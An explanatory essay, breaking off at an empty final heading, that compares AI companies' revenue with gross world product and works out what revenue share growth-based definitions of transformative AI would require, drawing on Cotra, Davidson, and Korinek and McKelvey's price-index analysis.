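# AI Revenue and the Growth-Rate Definition of Transformative AI

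## AI revenue, world output and growth rates

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because that comparison is hard to measure, many writers define it numerically, as AI that raises the yearly growth of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3% to roughly 30%. No such jump has happened yet, but AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year since 2023, and forecasters often track it as a possible early sign of one. How large would that revenue have to be, relative to world output, for the world economy to grow 30% a year?

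### World output and its growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, which is the sum of all countries' gross domestic product (GDP). Final goods are those that reach their last user. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker bought to make it does not, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour.

The standard GWP figures come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In April, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gave a GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the IMF's October data, puts it at just over $128 trillion. Journalists often use a rounder number, as Nolan (2026) does in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, which takes world GDP to be $120 trillion. The round number makes the arithmetic easier to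 follow, but it is about 6% below the newest estimate. Using it therefore makes any share of GWP look slightly too large, though the difference is too small to affect the argument.

Nominal output, which is measured in current dollars, can rise because the world makes more things or because the same things cost more. Statisticians divide it by a price index, a measure of how much prices have changed, to get real output. In the IMF's April figures, nominal GWP rises 6.9%, from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026, while real growth at market exchange rates is only 2.6%. Higher prices and movements of other currencies against the dollar account for the difference. The tenfold acceleration refers to real output, because a 30% annual rise in prices alone would not make the world richer.

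The familiar "about 3%" depends on how economists convert rupees and yuan into dollars to add up countries' output. They can use market exchange rates, at which banks trade currencies, or purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, at which a given basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. PPP gives poorer countries' output more weight because haircuts and rents are cheaper there. For 2026, Statistics Times (2026) shows the United States as the world's largest economy at market rates, $11.2 trillion ahead of China, and China as the largest at PPP, $11.7 trillion ahead. The choice also affects world growth, because many poorer countries are growing fast. The IMF's headline forecast of 3.1% for 2026 uses PPP weights, and the 2.6% above is the same forecast with market weights. The IMF lowered its headline forecast to 3.0% in July and raised it back to 3.1% in October, with a forecast of 3.4%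 for 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

Small yearly percentages compound into very different futures. If output grows at a rate g each year, the time it takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years, roughly a human generation. At 30% it doubles in about 2.6 years. Over a decade, 3% growth makes the economy a third larger and 30% growth makes it almost fourteen times as large. In the first year alone, 30% growth on a GWP of $120 trillion would add $36 trillion, more than the whole current output of the United States.

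The IMF's tables contain growth rates like this only for very small economies in unusual circumstances. Guyana, which had just begun to pump offshore oil, grew 63% in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The fastest year of world growth since 2018 was 2021, when output grew 6.7% as it recovered from the pandemic.

### Revenue, run rate and value added

A firm's revenue is what its customers pay it over some period. AI developers earn theirs mainly from subscriptions and from usage fees charged per token, a chunk of text a few characters long. This revenue is growing so fast that annual totals quickly go out of date, so the companies and the press prefer the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

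Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes how it calculates its revenue run rate. It multiplies the last 28 days' usage fees by 13, multiplies one month's subscription fees by 12, and adds the two (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). For 31 October 2026, this gives about $81 billion. One strong month or holidays can move the figure a good deal. Anthropic also cautions that nobody outside the company has verified it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

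A growing firm's run rate is well above its revenue for the year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Even if it earned at October's pace for the whole fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, a third below the run rate. GWP is a calendar-year total, so dividing a run rate by it gives the share that AI companies have reached at the time of measurement, which is higher than their share for the whole year.

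GDP also sums value added rather than revenue. A firm's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. Suppose a student pays $20 a month for a tutoring app. The app firm spends $12 of this on tokens from a model developer, and the developer spends $7 of the $12 on computing from a cloud company. (Assume for simplicity that the cloud company buys no inputs.) The three firms' revenues add up to $39. Their value added is $8, $5 and $7, which adds up to the $20 the student paid. Measuring "AI revenue" by adding the app firm's sales to the developer's would give $32, which counts the $12 for tokens twice.

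When an AI company's customer is a business, as most of Anthropic's large customers are, the payment buys an input to what that business sells. A law firm's AI bill, for example, enters GDP only through the price of its legal services. AI revenue is therefore not strictly a portion of GWP, and the combined revenue of all the world's firms is far more than 100% of GWP. The revenue share, meaning AI revenue divided by GWP, is best read as a measure of the AI industry's size relative to the world economy.

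OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform. OpenAI books only the part that the platform passes on, while Anthropic books the full price, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, OpenAI would report $80 and Anthropic $100. Comparisons between the two companies therefore somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

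Estimates of AI revenue also depend on which firms they include. For its earlier estimates, covering 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI counted only what outside customers paid developers for the developers' own models. That rule prevents double counting, but it excludes Microsoft's sales of products built on OpenAI's models, which may have been the largest source of AI revenue at the time, with a reported run rate of $13 billion in January 2025. It also excludes whatever Google gains by putting its own models into its search engine, since no customer pays for that separately.

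### How large AI revenue is now

OpenAI's run rate was about $210 million at the start of 2023. You and Bye trace the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic from then to about $105 billion in August 2026. The last row of the table adds Anthropic's $81 billion for the end of October to OpenAI's latest figure, $50 billion for the end of November.

| Date | Run rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Share of a $120 trillion GWP |
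|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 0.002% |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 0.005% |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 0.025% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 0.09% |
| October–November 2026 | $131 billion | 0.11% |

These figures are estimates with real margins of error. Another estimate from the summer of 2026, which Axios took from the investment research platform Funda, put the two companies' total revenue at about $120 billion. It put Anthropic's revenue at $71 billion, more than that of Starbucks and McDonald's combined.

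The OpenAI figure in the last row is much lower than one reported elsewhere. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from people familiar with the finances that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In December, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before. The two figures cannot both be right unless they measure different things, and OpenAI's quarterly revenue is more consistent with the lower one. The company told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that much in September, it would have earned only $4.2 billion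 in July and August together, yet by You and Bye's figures it was already earning more than $3 billion a month in August. A run rate of about $50 billion at the end of the quarter is consistent with these figures.

Revenue growth has slowed since the spring, when it was exceptionally fast. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, against $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue therefore rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. Part of the slowdown came from lower prices on new models and contractual discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue is a nominal quantity, so when prices fall, customers' use of AI can grow faster than their spending on it. Anthropic's run rate rose about 14%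 in October, but in the same filing the company warned investors that this growth will slow, possibly sharply. The two companies' combined total rose by about a quarter in three or four months, from $105 billion to $131 billion. If that growth continued for a year, revenue would still roughly double.

Revenue for the rest of the industry is harder to estimate. The research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, put the revenue of all generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and so on) at a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting, and close to $200 billion by August. Other specialized model developers can account for very little of the difference between this total and the two leaders' revenue, since each was below $1 billion a year at last report. Most of the difference must come from large technology companies and firms that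 sell products built on other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have added some $26 billion since August, so $200 billion is probably a little low for December, but it is the best recent figure for the whole industry.

### The present revenue share

AI revenue of $200 billion is 0.17% of a gross world product (GWP) of $120 trillion, or about $1 for every $600 of world output. With the IMF's newer GWP figure of $128 trillion, the share would be 0.16%.

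You and Bye describe the same $200 billion as "around one-thousandth" of the world economy, which is considerably smaller than its share at market exchange rates. Their figure fits gross world product at purchasing power parity (PPP). The IMF's PPP total for 2026 is $222.8 trillion, about three-quarters larger than the total at market rates, and $200 billion is 0.09% of it. PPP is useful for comparing how much people in different countries can consume, but it suits revenue shares badly because AI companies collect their revenue in dollars, or in currencies that they exchange for dollars at the market rate. The revenue shares below therefore use market exchange rates.

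In August 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeds $30 trillion, which is a quarter of GWP and 150 times the present revenue of the whole generative AI industry. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale, and Anthropic was said to have based this one on all the work that AI models could do. The company's reported revenue target for the end of the decade was much lower, at close to $200 billion a year.

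A revenue share, whether 0.17% or 25%, measures the size of AI sales relative to the economy at one time. The growth definition of transformative AI concerns how fast real output rises from year to year. A large industry can add little to growth if it has stopped expanding, so a revenue share alone cannot determine a growth rate. Connecting the two requires deciding which assumptions to use and then working out what revenue share they imply for a world economy growing at 30% a year.

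## What the growth definitions of transformative AI require

The tenfold acceleration is only one definition of transformative AI. Others set a lower threshold or don't specify a growth rate, and some would apply to an AI system before anyone had paid to use it. How much revenue would accompany transformative AI therefore depends partly on which definition a forecaster uses.

### From a historical comparison to a growth rate

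The usual starting point is a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gave three more detailed tests, of which AI had to meet only one. AI would meet the first if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, and that technology then drove such a transition. It would meet the second if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. The third covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and other AI technologies that might drive the transition themselves.

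The tests for science and jobs concern what AI can do. Karnofsky noted that AI capable of research without human help might still work alongside human scientists, because the two could be faster together. An AI system could likewise meet the jobs test while employers kept hiring people, so the test sets no minimum for AI revenue.

Many readers underestimated the size of the transition Karnofsky meant. Open Philanthropy later explained that people who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually have a much smaller change in mind. To show the difference, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

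A historical comparison is still hard to use as a test, because people can compare different things. The decades since 1940 might already qualify on economic growth alone, since the world economy has grown much faster since then than it did during the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complained in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that writers were using the term "transformative AI" ambiguously.

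A growth rate is easier to check. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. A factor of ten roughly matches earlier changes in growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites long-run estimates in which world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would take it to 30%.

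### Growth that AI could cause

Cotra's definition assumes that AI is used wherever it would be profitable, so a program can meet the definition before economic growth rises. Suppose a developer finishes a program on 1 January that would raise world growth to 30% if every firm that could profit from it used it. By December only a few firms have adopted it, the developer has earned $10 billion, and the world economy has grown 3%. Under Cotra's definition, the program was transformative on 1 January, before it had earned anything. Slow adoption, cautious regulators and a shortage of chips can delay the growth without changing what the program could do.

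This suits the purpose of Cotra's report, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system. Its median estimate was 2052. The report forecasts when the software could exist, which is a separate question from how quickly businesses would adopt it. Davidson's summary of the definition, AI that drives GWP to grow by about 20–30% a year, omits the assumption, so anyone who knows only that summary would wait for the growth itself before calling AI transformative.

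The word "profitable" also leaves room for disagreement. A program that costs $1,000 an hour to run would be profitable in far fewer places than one that costs $1, so its effect on growth depends on the price of computing. Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* notes that if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push their price back up. Davidson uses a more exact condition for individual tasks, under which AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and organizations that made them a priority could finish them within a year. This excludes AI that could do a job only after a decade of reorganization, whereas Cotra's wording arguably includes it.

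Other writers call AI transformative only after its economic effect has happened. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact. It argues that performance on a fixed list of tasks is a risky guide because real work may include tasks nobody thought to list, whereas productivity growth appears only when a technology does useful work. Under this definition, the program in the example was not transformative in its first year and would not become transformative if the obstacles to its use remained.

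Open Philanthropy takes an intermediate position. It says it is forecasting when developments in AI will have more or less "locked in" a huge impact, even if most of that impact comes later. It suggests that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had occurred. Early AI revenue might be a sign that a huge impact is being locked in, but someone in 1810 would have struggled to tell from steam engine sales that the outcome was already settled.

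### Which growth, and for how long

Davidson's 2021 report defines explosive growth as growth in GWP of more than 30% a year. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so explosive growth could come from a breakthrough in biotechnology. AI could also be transformative in Cotra's sense while the economy grew at its usual pace.

A yearly growth rate can also mislead after a disaster. If a war cut GWP from $120 trillion to $90 trillion and output recovered the next year, the economy would have grown 33% without producing more than it did before the war. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring that GWP exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. In this example, GWP would have to exceed $156 trillion.

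One year of such growth is enough to meet their definition. But if output grew 30% in one year and then returned to 3% growth, it would be only 70% larger after ten years. That would hardly resemble the Industrial Revolution, so anyone who uses the growth rate as a stand-in for Karnofsky's comparison presumably means sustained growth.

The growth rate that counts as a tenfold acceleration depends on the baseline. Ten times the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 is 31% with PPP weights and 26% with market weights. On a GWP of $120 trillion, the difference is $6 trillion of new output in the first year. The baseline may also fall. Davidson considers it highly plausible that growth will stagnate this century, as population growth slows and new ideas become harder to find. If growth without AI fell to 1.5%, a tenfold acceleration would mean 15%, while the threshold for explosive growth would still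 be 30%.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes Erdil and Besiroglu's article, instead compares future growth with that of today's frontier economies, those with the highest incomes and most advanced technology. According to Davidson, output per person in those economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900. World output grows faster than this because population is rising and poorer countries are catching up.

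Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* also defines explosive growth as at least a tenfold increase in the growth rate, but it starts from per-person growth of 2%, which gives a threshold of 20%. If population grew 1% a year, total output would then grow about 21%, which would meet the debate's definition but fall well short of Davidson's threshold.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek have set a lower threshold, productivity growth of three to five times its historical average. Output per person has grown by an average of 2% a year, so by that measure the threshold is 6–10% a year. It would be even lower for total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital together, because that has grown more slowly.

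The thresholds lead to very different economies if growth continues for a decade:

| Yearly growth | How the figure arises | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Recent growth of total world output | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 6–10% | Three to five times 2% per person | 7–12 years | 1.8–2.6 times |
| 20% | Ten times 2% per person | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | Ten times 3% for total output | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

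None of these definitions has an upper limit. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding (2022) points out that 30% is much closer to present growth than to the rates some people expect from advanced AI. An economy that doubled every two months would grow 6,300% a year. "Explosive growth" covers both rates, although people would have years to adjust to 30% growth and only weeks to adjust to 6,300%.

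Economists do not always make growth part of the definition. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a 2025 conference for which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked researchers to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out the economic consequences. The phrase, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, means millions of AI systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster. One of the researchers, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace of human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued that GDP misses part of AI's effect, including free digital goods and better personalized services. An economy might therefore change faster than its measured growth rate indicates.

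### Davidson's measures of takeoff

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asks how quickly AI would go from mattering a good deal to transforming the world. The report treats the growth of AI's abilities separately from the growth of its effects, since either could be faster. Regulation might hold back very capable systems for decades. Or businesses might adopt advanced systems more quickly than earlier ones, allowing the economic effects to catch up.

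For the economic effects, Davidson suggests measuring time from the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP. This most naturally means that yearly output is $5 trillion higher than it would be without AI. That is about 4% of a $120 trillion world GDP and 25 times the present AI revenue of $200 billion. Revenue differs from added output, though, because AI can add more or less to output than customers pay for it.

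AI's effect on the growth rate depends on how quickly it adds to output as well as how much it adds. If AI's contribution rose steadily from zero to $5 trillion over ten years, it would raise annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 3% to 3.4%. If it rose to $5 trillion in one year, it would add about 4 points to that year's growth.

Davidson's preferred growth-based measure is the time the world economy takes to go from growing 5% a year to growing 20%. Growth of 5% is far enough above the recent rate to suggest that something unusual is happening. Davidson expects that people would struggle to keep up at 20%. Recovery from a war or disaster does not count towards the 5%, which would exclude the 2021 rebound from the pandemic.

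Davidson calls the start and end points "pretty arbitrary", because nothing in particular happens to an economy when it grows at exactly 5% or 20%. The choice still affects how long the takeoff appears to last. If the growth rate doubled every two years, it would take four years to rise from 5% to 20%, but almost seven to rise from 3% to 30%.

A less arbitrary method compares successive doublings of world output. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Davidson generalizes this comparison by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, the ratios would be 3 and 4. Davidson calls takeoff fast when the ratio is 4 or more and slow when it is 2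 or less.

By this measure, a tenfold acceleration between one doubling and the next would be extremely abrupt. The doubling time would drop from about 23 years to 2.6, a ratio of almost 9. In Davidson's historical data, the ratios for doublings since 1913 are all below 2. His best guess is that AI would produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, so growth would pass through intermediate rates on the way to 30%, but he gives more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8. Ratios are, however, harder to picture than a number of years.

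Davidson relies mainly on a measure of AI's abilities, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He chose this measure partly because the effects of advanced AI may appear late in economic statistics, and because a shortage of buildings and machines could hold back GDP. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed as they are.

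### What counts as AI causing the growth

Cotra's definition also requires that AI cause the acceleration, and causes are hard to separate in an economy. Suppose that AI revenue is 2% of a GWP of $120 trillion, and that both then grow 30% in real terms. AI revenue rises by $0.7 trillion, while the rest of the economy grows by more than $35 trillion. AI revenue is still 2% of GWP, whether AI designed the new factories and medicines behind much of the increase or was one useful input among many.

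Asking how much the economy would have grown without AI can give AI too much credit once people depend on it, as it can with any technology. Vinding observes that if combustion engines or telecommunications had suddenly disappeared in 1950, growth would have turned negative. By that test, each was responsible for all of the growth in 1950. A fairer comparison would be with a world that had never had the technology and had developed substitutes, but nobody can observe that world.

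Davidson expects growth to stay level or slow down unless advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, intervenes. If growth accelerates sharply and there is no other convincing cause, Davidson would therefore attribute most of the acceleration to AI. This reasoning by elimination is reasonable for a jump to 30%, which would need an extraordinary explanation. It is much less reliable for a rise from 3% to 4%, which an investment boom or faster growth in poor countries might also produce. Crediting another breakthrough instead of AI also requires knowing that the breakthrough did not itself come from AI. Under Karnofsky's science test, a biotechnology revolution that AI scientists could have produced would count as evidence for transformative AI.

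The definitions can also fail in the opposite direction, because AI might transform the world while growth stayed low. At 1% annual growth, the economy would take 150 years to become about four and a half times as large, compared with less than six years at 30%. Over those 150 years, AI could still take over most decisions in government and business. Vinding expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends even if AI overtakes people in most intellectual tasks, because energy, hardware and manufacturing would remain bottlenecks. Such a future could still carry serious risks, including a lasting "lock-in" of bad values or institutions.

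In an online exchange about these definitions, a critic raised the cases of software's unchanged share and of transformation at 1% growth with Karnofsky. Karnofsky agreed that the term "transformative AI" was vague and unsuitable for professional forecasters, but said that it pointed at something important and that no better description had turned up. Karnofsky also noted that Cotra's report allows for AI that is transformative without literally producing the growth in the definition. The critic replied that forecasting the year transformative AI would arrive then made little sense, since nobody could say clearly whether the forecast had come true.

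Karnofsky's defence is persuasive for deciding what a foundation should prepare for, since a danger can deserve attention without showing up in GDP, but the critic's point is stronger for inferring transformative AI from a revenue figure. Calculating the revenue share requires a measurable growth rate, so the relevant condition is that real GWP actually grows about 30% a year, for several years and from a new peak. AI that could cause such growth but has not yet done so may have any level of revenue, including none.

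## What revenue share a tenfold acceleration would need

For real GWP to grow 30% a year, AI must keep adding output every year. As with Davidson's threshold of $5 trillion, the effect on growth depends on how quickly a gain comes. A 20% gain in world output adds about 20 percentage points to growth if it comes in one year, but only about 1.8 points a year if it is spread evenly over ten. AI companies could end up with the same revenue in both cases.

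Growth returns to its usual 3% once the gain is complete, even if customers keep paying for AI. A company that cuts its costs with an AI system in 2030 has to renew its subscription in 2031 to keep its costs at the lower level. The second payment also counts as AI revenue, but it brings no further growth.

After ten years, an economy growing 30% a year would be about ten times as large as if it had grown 3% a year. A one-time improvement of 20%, or even 100%, would fall far short of that.

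### The accounting rule

A revenue share can yield a growth rate only together with an assumption about how fast AI output is growing. Suppose that AI accounts for $12 trillion of a $120 trillion GWP and that AI output doubles in a year while everything else grows 3%. AI adds $12 trillion and the rest of the economy adds $3.2 trillion, so GWP grows by $15.2 trillion, or 12.7%. In general,

g = s·a + (1 − s)·r,

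where g is the growth of real GWP, s is the AI sector's share of GWP at the start of the year, a is the real growth of AI output and r is growth in the rest of the economy. The term s·a is AI's growth contribution. Solving for the share gives

s = (g − r) / (a − r).

The calculations here treat all AI revenue as value added, so s is the revenue share. This is less wrong for the whole AI sector than for a single developer, because the sector includes the cloud companies and chipmakers that developers pay. The calculations also assume constant prices for now.

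With g at 30% and r at 3%, the required share depends heavily on AI's own growth:

| Real growth of AI output | Share of GWP needed at the start of the year | Amount, if GWP is $120 trillion | Share at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | $69 trillion | 66% |
| 100% (doubles) | 28% | $33 trillion | 43% |
| 200% (triples) | 14% | $16 trillion | 32% |
| 900% (grows tenfold) | 3% | $3.6 trillion | 23% |

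Even the smallest of these amounts is 18 times the present AI revenue of $200 billion. The largest is about 345 times as much.

The starting amounts differ by a factor of 19, but the new AI output is nearly the same in every row, at $32–35 trillion. The rest of the economy can contribute at most 3 of the 30 percentage points of growth, so AI has to contribute at least 27, whatever size it starts from. For comparison, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion between the start of 2026 and the autumn. If all of that were new output, it would equal 0.08% of GWP, and AI's contribution to growth would have to be more than 300 times as large.

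The 3% growth rate for the rest of the economy is also an assumption. If AI raised growth elsewhere to 10%, for instance because its users gained more than they paid for it, the share needed when AI output doubles would fall from 28% to 22%. If the AI sector instead drew so much labor and capital from other industries that they stopped growing, the share would rise to 30%.

### Why no fixed share is enough

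The required share applies to one year only. If AI starts at 14% of GWP and its output triples in a year, GWP grows to 1.3 times its starting size and AI's share rises to 32%. If AI output kept tripling each year, GWP would grow about 65% in the second year and 116% in the third.

Keeping world growth at exactly 30% would require AI output to grow more slowly each year, by 88% in the second year, 62% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Over the same period, AI's share of the world economy would rise from 32% to 46% and then 57%. After ten years, AI would make up 92% of the economy and be growing only slightly faster than total world output.

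At constant prices, AI's share of GWP stays level only if AI grows at the same rate as everything else. For GWP to grow 30%, both would then have to grow 30%, whether AI's share was 1% or 50%. A statement such as "transformative AI means AI revenue of 14% of GWP" is incomplete without a growth rate for AI and a date, because the figure will be different a year later.

In practice, AI's price tends to fall as AI becomes abundant, and growth models differ on whether its share of spending would then rise, fall or stay the same. If the amount of AI rose steeply, growth could be fast even if AI's share of spending in current dollars stayed level. The growth rate would depend on how statisticians measure the amount of AI.

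### Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates AI output rather than revenue by calculating how much computing US AI data centers perform and adjusting for its improving quality. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did not work on this paper in that role. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

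Korinek and McKelvey estimated US spending on AI computing from data centers' electricity use, since computing rises in proportion to power for a given mix of chips. They combined projections of electricity use with data on the chips in the data centers to estimate how many hours each type of chip ran, then multiplied those hours by the chip's lowest rental price. By this method, spending was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, grew faster than spending because newer chips do more per dollar. It roughly tripled each year. A separate estimate from worldwide chip sales broadly agreed, after they adjusted for the difference in coverage.

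Data centers use this computing either to develop and train models or to answer users with finished models, which is called inference. Companies disclose very little about the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that each use takes half.

Next they built a price index for inference using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token at a given level fell about 97% a year, a factor of 35. But the number of tokens per answer grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by a factor of about 16, or 94%. Since spending on inference rose 2.4-fold a year, the real output of inference rose about 39-fold.

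For training, they used an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Combined with the growth in computing, this made the real output of training grow almost ninefold a year. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, ranks algorithmic progress as the largest source of growth, ahead of new data centers and better chips.

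Finally, Korinek and McKelvey calculated an "AI GDP", the GDP of an imaginary island that holds all the data centers and AI laboratories and buys its electricity and labour from elsewhere. It equals the value of AI services and newly trained models minus those purchases. For 2025, they counted $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of training, and subtracted $23 billion for electricity and labour. This left about $251 billion, up 145% from 2024. Adjusted for quality, real AI GDP grew roughly 27-fold (about 2,600%) in both 2024 and 2025.

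The $251 billion is not AI revenue. At the start of 2026, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was only $30 billion. Korinek and McKelvey calculated the $164 billion in sales of AI services by adding 50% to the estimated cost of inference computing, based on the margins of AI companies. Their method therefore counts free chatbot use as if it were paid for. It also counts training, which customers don't buy, as investment, just as national accounts do with other research and development.

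### Four answers from four indexes

Suppose that AI output grows 27-fold in a year, as in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, while other output grows 3% and AI's share of spending in current dollars stays the same. AI's price would then have to fall about 96% relative to other prices. What share of spending would AI need for real GWP to grow 30%?

The required revenue share depends on how statisticians combine AI's growth with growth in everything else. They cannot add AI answers to loaves of bread, so they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. When relative prices change a lot during the year, the result depends on which prices they use. In the formulas below, A is AI's growth factor, 27, and R is the growth factor for everything else, 1.03.

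| Index | How it combines growth rates | Formula | Share needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Values both years' output at start-of-year prices | 1 + g = s·A + (1 − s)·R | 1% |
| Fisher | Takes the geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche | 1 + g = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 2% |
| Törnqvist | Averages logarithmic growth, weighted by average spending shares | ln(1 + g) = s·ln A + (1 − s)·ln R | 7% |
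| Paasche | Values both years' output at end-of-year prices | 1/(1 + g) = s/A + (1 − s)/R | 22% |

On a GWP of $120 trillion, the required AI revenue ranges from $1.2 trillion to $26 trillion. The economies in the table differ only in the size of their AI sectors, so this spread comes entirely from the price weights used to measure growth. If AI accounts for 2.2% of spending and its output increases 27-fold, the economy grows about 60% at start-of-year prices, when AI is expensive, but only 5% at end-of-year prices, when it is much cheaper. The Fisher index gives 30%, which is far from both figures.

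Statisticians have had this problem with computers. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 at the prices of several earlier years. It was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Using 1970 prices gives computers enormous weight because the computing power Americans bought in 1998 would have been extremely expensive in 1970. By that measure, US growth in 1998 passed the threshold for explosive growth, but hardly anyone would say the economy was undergoing a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

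Problems like this led the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, to adopt a chained Fisher index in 1996. The index calculates growth between neighbouring periods using prices from both, then links the results. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, explains the effect with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each, computer output grows 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow. With fixed prices, measured growth climbs towards 10% because computers make up an ever larger share of output valued at those prices, even though their share of spending stays at half. With chained prices, growth stays at 5%, the spending-weighted average of the two growth rates.

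Chaining works well when prices change modestly from one period to the next. AI prices fall 96% within a year, so the weights need updating more than once a year. If statisticians updated them every month, and AI's growth and price decline were spread evenly over the year, the required share would be 6% with the Laspeyres index, 8% with the Paasche index and 7% with the other two. The Törnqvist result of 7% is therefore the best of the four answers when AI grows this fast. It corresponds to about $8.6 trillion, or 43 times present AI revenue.

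The choice of index also affects measured growth within the AI sector. For their broader measure of AI production, Korinek and McKelvey took a simple average of growth in inference (about 3,800%) and training (about 780%), which gave nearly 2,300%. A geometric average of the two growth factors gives about 1,750%.

Dividing real AI GDP by real US GDP does not give AI's share of the economy either, because chained quantities do not add up to a total. As Jones points out, only the ratio in current dollars is a true share, and the "real" ratio can exceed 100%. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the US economy, but they estimate that AI's share of US GDP in current dollars was below 1%.

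With a constant revenue share, the whole acceleration would also appear in the price index. If prices outside AI were stable, spending on AI and on everything else would each rise 3%, and so would GWP in current dollars. Real GWP would rise 30% only because the general price index fell by about 21%. Revenue growth would look normal, and the quality adjustment would determine whether the tenfold acceleration had occurred.

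### How fast AI prices are falling

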